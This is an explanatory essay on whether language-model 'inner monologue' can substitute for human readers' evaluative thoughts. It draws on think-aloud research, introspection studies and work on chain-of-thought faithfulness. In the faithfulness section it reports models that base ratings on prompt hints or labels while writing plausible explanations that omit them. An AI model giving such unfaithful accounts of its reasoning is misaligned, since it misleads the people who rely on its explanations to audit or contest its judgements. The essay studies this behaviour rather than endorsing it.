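# Synthetic inner monologue as a substitute for human evaluative thinking

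## What synthetic inner monologue is and what it is meant to replace

Synthetic inner monologue is text that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes to represent what an imagined reader notices, expects, doubts and likes while reading. Real readers have such thoughts all the time but almost never write them down, so collections of human judgements tend to contain scores without reasons. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to the fact that spelling out one's reasoning takes much longer than giving a label. Most rating software also has no place to record it. A model can supply the missing thoughts for any text, in any quantity. Whether they can stand in for people's thoughts depends on what "stand in" means, and the possible meanings lead to different answers even in a very small case.

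### The ferry passage

The passage below is an invention, and so are the two responses to it.

> The ferry was late, so Piet counted the gulls on the harbour wall. There were eleven. When he looked up from his watch there were ten, and the old man at the far end was gone as well. Piet decided it was none of his business and went to buy a coffee.

Hanna, a volunteer in a reading study, sees one sentence at a time on a screen. The experimenter has told her to say whatever comes into her head. This is everything she says, with a slash wherever she moves on to the next sentence:

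> Okay, ferry. / Eleven. Mm. / Wait, was there an old man? I don't … no. Huh. / Ha. Coffee. Yeah, I like that.

She gives the passage a 5 as a story opening, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good). When the experimenter asks why, she answers, "The coffee, I suppose. It was funny."

A language model receives the same passage and the same scale, with an instruction to write a reader's thoughts and then a rating. It produces this, and also gives a 5:

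> Counting the gulls sets a patient, observant mood and hints that the character copes with delay by imposing order on it. The old man's disappearance is unsettling because the narrator mentions it in passing. Piet's indifference in the final sentence contrasts well with my own growing curiosity. The pacing is assured, though I would have liked a stronger sense of place.

Real examples show the same difference in manner. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared 630 remarks that ten students made while working through chemistry problems with remarks that GPT-4.1 wrote in the role of a student for the same moments. Where one student said "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would go step by step and then solved the whole problem. The model's remarks scored 0.16 against the students' on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect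 match. Giving the model the full problem and the tutor's feedback raised the score only to 0.19 and made the output even smoother and more long-winded. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the prompts were deliberately bare, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer systems.

Essay marking shows a similar contrast, although human commentary is uneven and sometimes longer than the models'. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), three human assessors averaged between 17 and 26 tokens (words or pieces of words) when they commented on the first of nine criteria, against 79 to 98 for three models. The models always commented on every criterion, while one of the humans usually left seven of the nine blank. On another criterion, the same person averaged 147 tokens, more than any of the models.

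### From thinking to words

*Evaluative cognition* means the mental processes by which a person comes to judge something good or bad, or better or worse than something else. Hanna's includes whatever happened in her mind between the first gull and the 5. She could notice only some of it, and nobody else can observe any of it. Other people get a *verbal report* instead, which is anything a person says or writes about their own thinking.

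A *think-aloud* is a procedure for collecting such reports in which people say whatever passes through their mind while they do a task. The transcript of one person's report on one task is a *protocol*. Hanna's remarks between sentences count as a *concurrent* report, and her answer about the coffee counts as a *retrospective* one because she gave it after she had finished. The distinction is not always sharp. Van den Broek (2026), in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, points out that readers in most such studies speak after each sentence or short stretch of text, and would call that "near concurrent".

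The procedure draws heavily on the work of the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who held that people can put into words what they are attending to at the time. But reading a word also automatically activates related words and memories, and van den Broek notes that think-aloud methods mainly capture the processes readers start deliberately and are aware of.

They also capture much that is not evaluation. Only one of the ten main categories in van den Broek's coding scheme covers judgements of the text's quality or clarity. Among the schoolchildren in the studies van den Broek reviews, both good and struggling readers mostly repeated the text, paraphrased it or drew inferences from it. They rarely evaluated it or reacted emotionally. Undergraduates who read for entertainment evaluated more than those who read to study. Hanna fits this pattern fairly well, repeating a word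 or two, checking whether she has missed something, laughing, and passing judgement once. The model passes judgement in nearly every sentence, as a reviewer would, which is probably more often than anyone does while reading.

The word "monologue" can also mislead, because it suggests that a text is already running in the reader's head. How often people report thinking in words depends heavily on how researchers ask. The review *Inner Speech* describes an early study in which students filled in a short questionnaire whenever a beeper went off at random; they reported interior monologue in about three quarters of the samples. A later method trains people to describe only the moment just before the beep, without generalising about how they usually think, and finds inner speech in 20–25% of samples. Estimates differ even more for how often people silently speak the words they are reading. Hurlburt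 (2018) contrasts one team's estimate of 59% of the time with about 3% from his own group, and warns against confusing an experience with a report of it. A model that writes inner monologue is therefore imitating a kind of report, and there may have been no inner text behind the reports it imitates.

*Synthetic commentary* is text that a language model writes in the form of a reader's thoughts about a text, such as what the model wrote about the ferry. A *verdict* is the final rating or choice that a reader or a model makes, here the two 5s. *Chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer on any task. The model's paragraph about gulls and pacing is both synthetic commentary and the chain of thought for its 5, because the model wrote it before giving the rating. If the model had rated first, the same paragraph would be an explanation after the fact rather than chain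 of thought.

### Three relations that can fail separately

Suppose each transcript omits something that affected the rating. At the third sentence, Hanna remembered her grandfather, who used to fish from a wall like that one. She didn't mention the memory, but without it she would have given the passage a 4. The model's prompt included a line above the passage stating that the story had won a prize. Without that line, the model's rating drops to 3.

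*Veridicality* is how accurately a person's report reflects their thinking. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides failures of veridicality into errors of omission and commission. Hanna makes one of each. Her protocol leaves out the grandfather, and she later attributes a point to the coffee when it was due to the memory. Both errors are plausible. Yang and colleagues cite research in which raters and language learners failed to voice thoughts that passed too quickly, or held back thoughts they considered private, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot say accurately why they judged as they did.

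Another problem, known as *reactivity*, is that reporting thoughts can change them, even if the report is accurate. In a study by Yang and colleagues, nine of the students thought aloud while filling gaps in a passage, and eight of those nine felt that talking had hampered them. Hanna might not have paused over the old man if nobody had been waiting for her to speak.

*Resemblance* is how closely synthetic commentary matches what real readers say about the same text. Both are in words, so a researcher with enough protocols can measure it. One reader is a poor standard, since the next might react differently to the same passage. The *human ceiling* is how closely one group of readers matches another, which is the most that anyone can expect of a synthetic reader.

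*Faithfulness* concerns only how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish this quality from others they might want in an explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer directly while the written reasoning merely looks plausible. The prize line influenced the answer directly. A model's written reasoning can fail in the same two ways as a person's, by including something that does not represent the true reasoning or by omitting something that mattered causally to the answer. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns a model against both.

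Experiments have also found counterparts to the prize line. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) had models compare pairs of summaries and changed only the labels, which showed the true source, the wrong source, or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. These changes should not affect a reliable judge's ranking or explanation. The models showed substantial rationalisation in line with the labels, and their explanations could be persuasive even when they cited features of the text that had not caused the choice. In its survey of earlier work on reasoning more generally, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models frequently base an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint.

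Small changes to the ferry case show that resemblance and faithfulness can vary separately. If the model is told to sound like a volunteer in a reading study, it might write, "Gulls, okay. Hang on, what old man? Ha, coffee." Resemblance is now high, but the rating still depends on the prize, so the commentary is as unfaithful as before. The model might instead write, "This won a prize and I see no errors, so 5." If removing the prize line lowers the score, that sentence is much more faithful than the elegant paragraph about mood and contrast, but it doesn't resemble anything Hanna could have said, because she never saw the line.

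The halting version has a further weakness. It matches Hanna's protocol so closely that it also leaves out the grandfather. We can compare synthetic commentary only with a person's reports of their thinking, not with the thinking itself. A claim to have reproduced human evaluative cognition therefore needs both resemblance and veridicality, and is no stronger than the weaker of the two. Faithfulness does not repair that claim, because a model may describe its own workings perfectly and still work nothing like Hanna.

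Agreement between verdicts is a separate matter, and the easiest to check. For *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) gathered 430 questionnaires from 81 adults who read literary excerpts in seven steps and rated their feelings after each one, including how pleasant and how aroused they felt. Three recent models rated the same steps without seeing what came next. When the readers' average pleasantness rating moved at least half a point against the usual trend for that position in an excerpt, the models got the direction right 69–76% of the time. This is evidence that models can track how readers respond to a particular text. But the models returned only numbers, and different trains of thought can lead to the same number, as when Hanna said 5 because of a memory and the model said 5 because of a prize. Su and colleagues say that their task "does not assume that a model is a reader".

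### What each use requires

Developers put synthetic commentary to three main uses, which lean on these relations very differently.

Synthetic inner monologue is used most literally when a model serves as a *simulated reader*. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a story segment by segment and returns a score from 0 to 100 for suspense or humour, with a one-sentence reason. As another model writes, the system keeps whichever of six candidate continuations scores closest to the target. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) applies the idea to science news. Its simulated readers answer questions from background knowledge, read an article, and then answer again without the text, using only a short memory of it. The improvement in their answers measures what a reader would have learned.

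This use depends on the model's judgments resembling those of human readers, often only in their verdicts. Li and colleagues compared their model's scores with those of ten native English speakers and found broad agreement, although scores less than 10 points apart were hard to distinguish in the human ratings. That agreement may well be enough for choosing among continuations, but it doesn't test the one-sentence reasons. An author who cuts the old man because a simulated reader found him confusing is assuming that real readers find him confusing too. If the author also expects the cut to raise the simulated score, the reason must also be faithful to how the model produced that score.

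Commentary can also serve as an *explanation attached to a rating*, including a rating someone else gave. Zhang and colleagues start from human ratings that came without reasons. A model reads the item and writes several candidate lines of reasoning, each ending in a rating. The procedure discards those whose rating differs from the human's and keeps the first that remains as a reconstruction of what the rater thought. Applied to the ferry passage, it would accept the polished paragraph about mood and pacing as Hanna's reasoning, because it ends in 5, the rating Hanna gave. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a matching rating makes a plausible reconstruction more likely but does not guarantee it, and they do not study whether the reasoning is valid. They aim to make model raters agree better with human ones, which they can test on held-out ratings. A matching rating does not establish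 the resemblance or veridicality needed to read the reconstructions as a record of human thought.

If the rating is the model's own, the commentary needs to be faithful to what produced it. A writer appealing a low mark or a company auditing an automatic judge wants to know why the model gave that mark. Commentary that sounds exactly like a thoughtful human reader can mislead them, because it makes a rating based on a prize or a badge look like a judgment of the text.

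The remaining use adds commentary to the *training text* of a new model. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of roughly 500 million documents. The model that wrote them was given only the text before the insertion point and followed a constitution, a document that sets out the values the new model should have. In that style, a note on the ferry passage might read, "A man has vanished beside deep water. I would have gone to look," without any volunteer having said anything similar. Other projects annotate text for comprehension. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a model interleave thoughts with the original text. *REER-PT* (2026) adds short notes where the next sentence is hard to predict, and refines each note according to how much easier it makes that sentence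 to predict.

Annotations like these can succeed without any of the three relations. Their makers can judge them by what the trained model does, and Minder and colleagues want their model to hold certain values whether or not typical readers hold them. But anyone who says that annotations teach a model how people evaluate what they read is claiming resemblance and, implicitly, veridicality. And once the trained model writes its own reflections alongside its answers, anyone who relies on those reflections to understand the answers needs them to be faithful. Training on data that sounds human cannot ensure this.

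## When thinking aloud reflects what a person is thinking

For much of the twentieth century, experimental psychologists would have given little weight to Hanna's remarks about the ferry. They regarded such reports as introspection, which might suggest ideas for research but could not confirm them. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) pointed out that the same psychologists were inconsistent, because they accepted a volunteer's spoken "yes" or "no", also a verbal response, as hard data. Ericsson and Simon wanted a theory of how people produce reports of their thinking, much as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rough theory of the balance. With such a theory, a researcher could work out in advance which reports to believe.

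### From attention to speech

The theory distinguishes two kinds of memory. Long-term memory holds an enormous amount but is slow to use. Short-term memory contains only what a person is attending to now or attended to a moment ago, perhaps four familiar items, and new items push out old ones. People can put the contents of short-term memory straight into words. They must first retrieve anything else from long-term memory, and if it isn't there, they can only infer or guess.

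When Hanna reaches "There were eleven", she recognises the words in a tenth of a second or less. The steps of that recognition never enter her short-term memory, so she cannot describe them. The result does enter, along with anything it brings to mind, and she can say "Eleven" until the next sentence displaces it. Some of what she attended to passes into long-term memory, where she may find it later, but Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item there takes eight to ten seconds, so a passing thought may not be stored at all.

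Their example comes from arithmetic. An adult who adds 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7 and has no intermediate step to report. To multiply 17 by 45, the person has to keep in mind a carried 3 and then 315 on the way to 765, and can say each of these aloud. As practice gradually makes a skill automatic, it speeds up and its intermediate results stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to say about a routine step than a beginner.

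If Hanna's liking for the coffee sentence comes to her as quickly as a familiar word does, she can report that she likes it but has no access to what made her like it. Ericsson and Simon did not discuss literary taste, but they listed emotions, along with loud noises and sudden movements, among the things that interrupt attention. They expected people to report such interruptions less completely than an orderly train of reasoning.

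### Three levels of report

What matters next is how much work a person has to do between having a thought and saying it. Ericsson and Simon divided this work into three levels:

- **Level 1, direct speech.** The thought is already in words and the person says it, as Hanna does with "Eleven."
- **Level 2, recoding.** The thought is in some other form, such as a picture, and the person has to find words for it. Hanna might see the empty end of the harbour wall in her mind and say, "Huh, gone."
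- **Level 3, filtering or inferring.** The instruction asks for something beyond the thoughts themselves. Drivers who have to report every traffic hazard must keep checking whether what they see counts as one. People who have to give reasons must often produce thoughts that they would not otherwise have had.

Direct speech should not change the course or speed of a person's thinking. Recoding takes some effort, so it may slow the person down, and it may leave gaps in what they say when the task needs that effort, but the sequence of thoughts should stay much the same. Filtering and inferring can change the sequence because they bring in information that the person would not have attended to while working silently.

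According to the theory, a report should also be accurate when it draws on something the person attended to and still remembers. It becomes unreliable when the question is about something the person never attended to, because the person then has to infer the answer. Ericsson and Simon used this to explain why Nisbett and Wilson had found people so poor at identifying the causes of their own behaviour. They argued that the questions were about information that had never been in short-term memory.

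Some of the evidence for Level 3 came from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. In 1962, Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith required some players to state a reason for every move. Those players solved the puzzle in fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. A follow-up experiment found the same reduction in moves when players formed their reasons silently, so the benefit came from having to find reasons, and saying them aloud added nothing.

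People asked to think aloud easily start explaining instead. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, observed that people, especially students, strongly expect to have to explain themselves to a listener, and recommended practice on simple tasks first. Someone thinking aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 says things like "carry the 2" and "let's see", mostly leaving phrases unfinished and rarely correcting them. When people explain, they monitor what they say, elaborate for the listener and tend to adopt tidier strategies that are easier to describe. By that standard, the language model's paragraph about gulls and pacing imitates an explanation, although Hanna's instruction was to think aloud.

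### Four instructions to a reader

A researcher could give Hanna any of the instructions below. They all sound like requests for her thoughts about the story, but they are very different under the theory.

| Instruction | Level | Expected effect on her reading | What her answer is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say whatever goes through your mind as you read." | 1 for thoughts already in words, 2 for images and feelings | Slower at most | Part of what she attended to, in order |
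| "Tell me whenever something strikes you as good or bad." | 3, filtering | She keeps checking for judgements and may make more of them | Judgements, some of which she made only because of the request |
| "Each time you like or dislike something, explain why." | 3, inferring | More deliberate reading, and possibly a different rating | A case for her opinion, which may not be what moved her |
| After the rating: "Why did you give it a 5?" | 3, inferring from memory | None, unless she expects the question | What she remembers, mixed with what seems a likely reason |

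The last question produced the answer "The coffee, I suppose." A question asked right after reading can work better if it is about a particular memory, such as what went through her mind when the old man disappeared, because some of that may still be in short-term memory. A general question about how she judges story openings is riskier because she could answer it from her beliefs about good writing without recalling anything about Piet.

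How a report is prompted also matters. Ericsson and Simon compared three ways a person might report having used a particular subgoal to solve a problem: mentioning it unprompted, naming it when asked whether they had any subgoals, or saying "yes" when asked about that specific one. All three convey the same fact, but a person can say "yes" without remembering the thought. Similarly, "Wait, was there an old man?" is much better evidence that Hanna was confused than a "yes" to the question "Did the old man confuse you?"

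The theory offers some protection against errors of commission, where a person reports a thought they didn't have, but much less against errors of omission. Ericsson and Simon accepted that think-aloud protocols are often incomplete, even when people follow the instructions. Hanna's protocol leaves out her memory of her grandfather, so it looks just like that of a reader who had no such memory.

### Does talking change the task?

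Researchers usually test for reactivity by giving the same task to people who think aloud and people who work in silence. Early results favoured the theory. In a 1973 experiment that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart solved about as many problems as 20 who stayed silent, but took about 50% longer. In another comparison, seven people who thought aloud while working on logic proofs explored much the same paths, right and wrong, as 64 who had worked silently.

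Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found this evidence less conclusive than it looked. Many of the studies were small, some measured only accuracy or only speed, and researchers who found that talking disturbed the task might not have published. So they chose four tasks, two that met the theory's conditions and two that strained them. In *anagrams*, students rearranged five letters into a word. In *gambles*, they picked whichever of two bets had the higher expected payoff. In *Raven's matrices*, they completed visual patterns, so thinking aloud meant putting pictures into words. In *mental addition*, they summed three three-digit numbers, which fills short-term memory with partial results.

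Each of the 24 students attended five two-hour sessions, one for training and one for each of four tasks. Students worked silently on one task, thought aloud on another, and on the remaining two solved each problem silently and gave a retrospective report afterwards. For one of these last two tasks, they tried to recall their thoughts while watching a replay of their eye movements over the problem. For the other, they saw either only the original problem or only their own answer. Each task had 45 scored problems.

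| Task | Effect on accuracy expected from the theory | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time when thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | None | Not significant | +44% |
| Gambles | None | +.20 | +22% |
| Raven's matrices | Possible, because of the pictures | Not significant | +7%, not significant |
| Mental addition | Possible, because of the memory load | −.14 | +7%, not significant |

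Talking raised the proportion of problems solved by 20 percentage points on gambles and lowered it by 14 on addition. The loss on addition fits Ericsson and Simon's earlier warning about tasks with a heavy memory load, but the gain on gambles does not fit their theory. One problem offered a .32 chance of $6.90 or a .54 chance of $4.30. Multiplying each chance by its payoff shows that the second bet is slightly better, at about $2.32 against $2.21. Doing this 45 times is tedious, and a student working alone can get by with a rough guess. Russo and colleagues suspected that students took more care when somebody would hear how they chose, though they called this speculation. For each task, the silent and think-aloud results each came from only six students, so the 20-point gain is not a precise estimate, but it is still hard to reconcile with their prediction of no change.

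A similar motive could affect a reader. If Hanna knows the experimenter will hear her opinion of the story, she may look harder for something worth saying, even when told to report only her passing thoughts.

People who reported their thinking afterwards, with only their answer to remind them, forgot a great deal. They made 25% to 74% fewer statements, depending on the task, than people who had talked while working. The loss reached 82% for early steps but only 30% for the final ones, so they remembered their conclusions better than the steps that led there.

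Students made more statements when they saw the problem again, but Russo and colleagues saw signs of fabrication in them. Those who saw an addition problem again after solving it described an average of 13.3 thoughts, compared with 10.1 from students who spoke while solving it. They probably worked through the sum again and reported the steps of the second attempt, or steps they assumed they must have taken. This is uncertain, because the spoken protocols are also incomplete and there is no perfect record of the original thinking. But it is a serious possibility whenever a researcher shows readers a text again and asks what they thought the first time.

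Accuracy and speed sometimes differed from the silent condition even when students reported their thoughts only after the task. They knew they would be asked, and may have worked more carefully or tried to memorise something to say.

Later evidence is more favorable to the theory on average. A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Instructions to describe or explain one's thoughts did improve performance, as the theory predicts for Level 3. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a later review, accepts this general pattern but adds that the effect of thinking aloud may depend on the task. The meta-analysis was a test of Ericsson's own theory, although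 its data came from many laboratories.

An average near zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between talking and silence across their four tasks combined, although talking improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another. Someone planning a study therefore needs to know how talking affects their own task.

In one study of graph reading, thinking aloud harmed performance even with proper instructions. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, asked 60 psychology students to interpret six line graphs, each showing how three variables were related. One group thought aloud, with no request for explanations. Another studied each graph silently before saying what it meant, and interpreted more of the graphs correctly. The difference probably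 didn't come from preparing a summary or from having an experimenter in the room, because students who thought aloud and then summarised scored about the same as the ordinary talkers, as did students who thought aloud with no experimenter in the room. With 15 students in each group, the size of the harm remains uncertain. Reading a graph is more like reading a text than solving a wooden puzzle is, since the graph stays in view and the student has to work out what it means.

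Thinking aloud seems to have little effect on how people answer verbal puzzles. *Tell Us What You Really Think* detected no effect on answers to trick questions, such as which place you would be in after overtaking the runner in second.

The largest experiment also found little disturbance from thinking aloud. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud and 60 work silently on the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. The talkers solved 49% of the problems and the silent group solved 53% of the same problems, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .067). Talkers took 125 seconds on average, about seven seconds longer than the silent group. The two groups also struggled with the same problems. Their success rates correlated at .79, close to the .83 between two random halves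 of the talkers. Thinking aloud therefore probably did not change how people solved the problems, though it may well have made them slightly less accurate.

In the think-aloud group, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the game, even though software prompted anyone who went quiet. Wurgaft and colleagues had to exclude these recordings, so the remaining protocols come from people and moments suited to thinking aloud.

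Nearly all of these tasks have right answers, so researchers could measure reactivity as a change in accuracy. Story ratings have no right answer, so the nearest equivalent is to have a second group read silently and compare the average and spread of the two groups' ratings. The average alone will not show whether thinking aloud makes some readers harsher and others kinder.

### Testing reports by predicting choices

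A silent control group can show whether talking disturbed people's thinking, but not whether they described that thinking accurately. To check accuracy, researchers need something to compare the words with, and in recent years several research teams have used the speaker's own choices.

Language models made it practical to code transcripts on a large scale. Two members of Wurgaft's team took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes each to code 50 Game of 24 transcripts by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early language model by today's standards, coded all 4,947 usable transcripts in under two hours for $74. It agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

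The largest collection of this kind, from *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025), pairs 44,038 transcripts with the speakers' choices in risky decisions, such as whether to take a sure sum or gamble on a larger one. Language models that read the transcripts predicted those choices better than neural networks and classic theories of decision-making did. The method also worked for new people after only a few examples, which suggests that many speakers reason in similar ways.

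*Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Xie, Xiong and Wilson, 2024), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, shows how such a test works. In it, 72 students made 19 choices and spoke their thoughts aloud before pressing a button. GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of the choices correctly when given each question and what the student had said, but only 51.1%, about the same as tossing a coin, when given the question alone. So the transcripts contained much information about the choices that GPT-4 could not get from the questions.

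But some of that information may have been trivial. If a student says "I'll take the sure thing" and then takes it, anyone listening could predict the choice without learning how the student decided. Xie and colleagues describe giving the model the full transcript and do not mention removing such statements. The comparison with older theories is also uneven, because those theories predict a choice from the sums and probabilities on offer, while the language model receives what the person said just before choosing.

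*Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026) used a language model to search people's free-text reports for predefined reasons for choosing between lotteries. The reasons it found agreed with the actual choice in 95% of cases. Reasons varied more between problems than between people, and a profile of the reasons typical of each problem predicted new choices about as well as established theories did.

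The 95% is an impressive result for the language model's ability to recognise reasons, but it is weak evidence that the reasons are true. *The Anatomy of Risky Choice*, a conference talk by Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff on the same approach, describes collecting the reports after each choice. A person who chose on impulse and justified it afterwards would almost certainly invent a reason that fitted the choice, so invented reasons could produce perfect agreement as easily as real ones. The success with new choices is more informative, although it shows which considerations go with which problems more than what moved a particular person.

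### When reports change the theory

Researchers often cannot work out how someone decided from their choices alone, because different mental procedures can lead to the same choices. If think-aloud reports reflect the procedure a person used, they should help researchers distinguish between the possibilities. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 people who had each talked through 19 risky choices.

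For each person, a language model wrote small computer programs that might describe how that person chose. It kept the best program so far and tried to improve it. In one condition the model received only the person's choices, and in the other it also received the think-aloud transcripts. The researchers scored the programs on ten further choices that the model had not received. They ran the search ten times per person in each condition and compared the best programs.

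Adding the transcripts improved the winning program's fit to the unseen choices for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%), and the average improvement was statistically significant. The program's form changed for 50 people (69.4%). Many winning programs moved from a family that calculates each option's value and directly compares the two, to one that first transforms and combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. Xie and colleagues conclude that transcripts can reveal mechanisms that behaviour alone cannot.

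The better fit supports them up to a point. The transcripts contained useful information about choices that the language model had not seen, which the announcement of a single decision could not explain. However, the search used those ten choices to pick its winners, so they were not a fully independent test in either condition.

The 69.4% figure is harder to interpret. The programs fell mainly into three families, and two random picks from three equally common families would differ two-thirds of the time. An unstable search could therefore produce a similar figure even if the transcripts had no effect. Ruling this out would require running the search twice on behaviour alone and counting how many people changed family. Xie and colleagues report no such comparison. They do report that the shifts followed a pattern, with 57% of the direct comparers moving to the same new family, but that figure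 also needs a baseline.

A more direct approach is to control how people think and see whether their words reveal it. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* describes two experiments on choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Someone offered $40 today or $55 in a month might judge what each offer is worth to them as a whole, or might compare the offers feature by feature, weighing the extra $15 against the month's wait. Three language models rated every transcript for signs of these two strategies.

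When people chose freely, individual differences in the ratings corresponded to differences in which mathematical model best fitted their choices. In the other experiment, participants received instructions about strategy, and the ratings reflected the resulting shift. This comes closer to testing veridicality than predicting a single choice does, because the experimenter knows something independently about what people were trying to do. It is still not conclusive, since participants told to compare features may talk about features simply to show that they are complying.

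### What prediction leaves open

If what people say while thinking aloud predicts what they do, it contains information about their behaviour, so the old view that such talk is worthless as data is wrong. To be an accurate report of their thinking, it must also describe the thinking that led to the behaviour.

Hanna's protocol shows that thinking aloud can predict a person's rating without including all the reasons for it. Anyone who reads "Ha. Coffee. Yeah, I like that" would correctly guess that she gave the passage a good rating. But the protocol omits her grandfather, and thinking of him raised her rating by a whole point. A thousand protocols with the same kind of gap could still predict ratings very well, if what readers say is usually enough to distinguish a high rating from a low one.

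We cannot detect reactivity from how well words predict ratings either. Suppose that saying "I like that" aloud commits Hanna to a higher rating than she would have given in silence. Her words would then predict her rating better because they helped cause it. We could detect this only by comparing ratings from people who think aloud with ratings from people who read the same passage silently.

Researchers can make the prediction harder by deleting every statement of the verdict from the transcript before the language model sees it. They can also use what a person says about one text to predict how that person will rate another text, or a changed version of the same one. If Hanna really likes the text because of the coffee, she should give a lower rating to a version in which Piet simply walks home. Predicting the effect of such a change correctly is a much harder test of a reason than fitting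 a rating she has already given.

Researchers can also check people's accounts of how they chose against the process inferred from their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* did this in five studies of choices between options that differ in several respects, such as homes to rent. The accounts varied in accuracy but were often very accurate. This is encouraging, though several different processes may fit the same choices, so the inferred process may itself be wrong. The method also requires knowing which attributes people might be weighing. For a rental home, these include the rent and the number of rooms. There is no comparable list for the opening of a story, and any such list would miss personal associations, such as a reader's memory of their grandfather.

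## How accurately people report the reasons for their judgements

Hanna could easily say why she gave the ferry passage a 5. Most people can just as easily say why they like a film or a colleague, but they can't say how they remembered their mother's maiden name. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) doubted that people can observe how a liking comes about any better than they can observe how a name comes to mind. If they can't, the reasons they give must come from somewhere else.

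They proposed that people infer their reasons from theories about causes, most of which they share with the people around them. Someone who enjoyed a party and says they liked the people there may not have looked inward at all. They may have asked themselves why people generally enjoy parties, found an obvious answer, and checked only that their worst enemies weren't there.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, and know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They doubted only that people have access to the process that connects a stimulus with a response. On this view, Hanna can be right that she liked the passage and that the coffee amused her, and still be guessing when she says the coffee is why she gave the passage a 5.

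Under this proposal, people can also give correct reasons. If a stranger has just hit someone, that person will accurately say why they dislike the stranger, because the blow is hard to forget and an obvious cause of dislike. If the proposal is right, people should give wrong reasons when the real cause seems implausible or escapes their notice, or when something plausible had no effect. An outsider who knows the same theories should give the same reasons, right or wrong, without having had the experience.

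### Two passages from *Rabbit, Run*

One of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments closely resembles asking readers for commentary. They had 152 psychology students read a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. In it, an alcoholic woman whose husband has just left her cleans her filthy home before her mother visits. While drunkenly washing her baby daughter, she accidentally lets the child drown. Some students read the selection as Updike wrote it. Others read it without a passage about the mess in the baby's crib, without a passage describing the baby, or without both passages.

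Everyone reported how much emotional impact the selection had. They then saw the two passages and said how each had affected that impact, or would have if it had been included.

Neither passage made a detectable difference to the selection's impact, with average ratings with and without each one differing by less than 0.10 on a 7-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had affected them, and of these, two and a half times as many thought it had increased the impact as thought it had reduced it. Students who had read the selection without the passages predicted almost exactly the same effects.

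These reports seemed plausible, since a description of a squalid crib would be expected to make the scene more harrowing. But students could reach that conclusion without reading the description, and those who had read it were no more accurate about its effect.

The result is less certain than it looks. Each comparison had roughly 76 readers per group, and if their ratings varied as much as ratings on such scales usually do, the study could have missed a true effect of up to about half a point. The selection may also have contained more squalor than it needed. If the drunkenness and the filthy house were enough to produce the same effect as the crib passage, a reader could be right that the crib had moved them and wrong only about how they would have reacted without it. That mistake would still matter to an editor deciding whether to cut the passage, who needs to know how readers would react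 without it.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded that students may have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. Asking someone how a passage affected them suggests that it did. Psychologists call such hints *demand characteristics*. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, took this objection much further and concluded that Nisbett and Wilson's data could not withstand it.

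### Stockings and a disliked teacher

People can also miss a real influence on their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

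Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some of these people may have suspected the truth and denied it to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) questions what the experiment tests. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is what introspection is about, and have also confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back. On this view, a shopper who compared the four pairs and decided that the last felt sheerest might be describing her decision correctly, without knowing why it felt that way.

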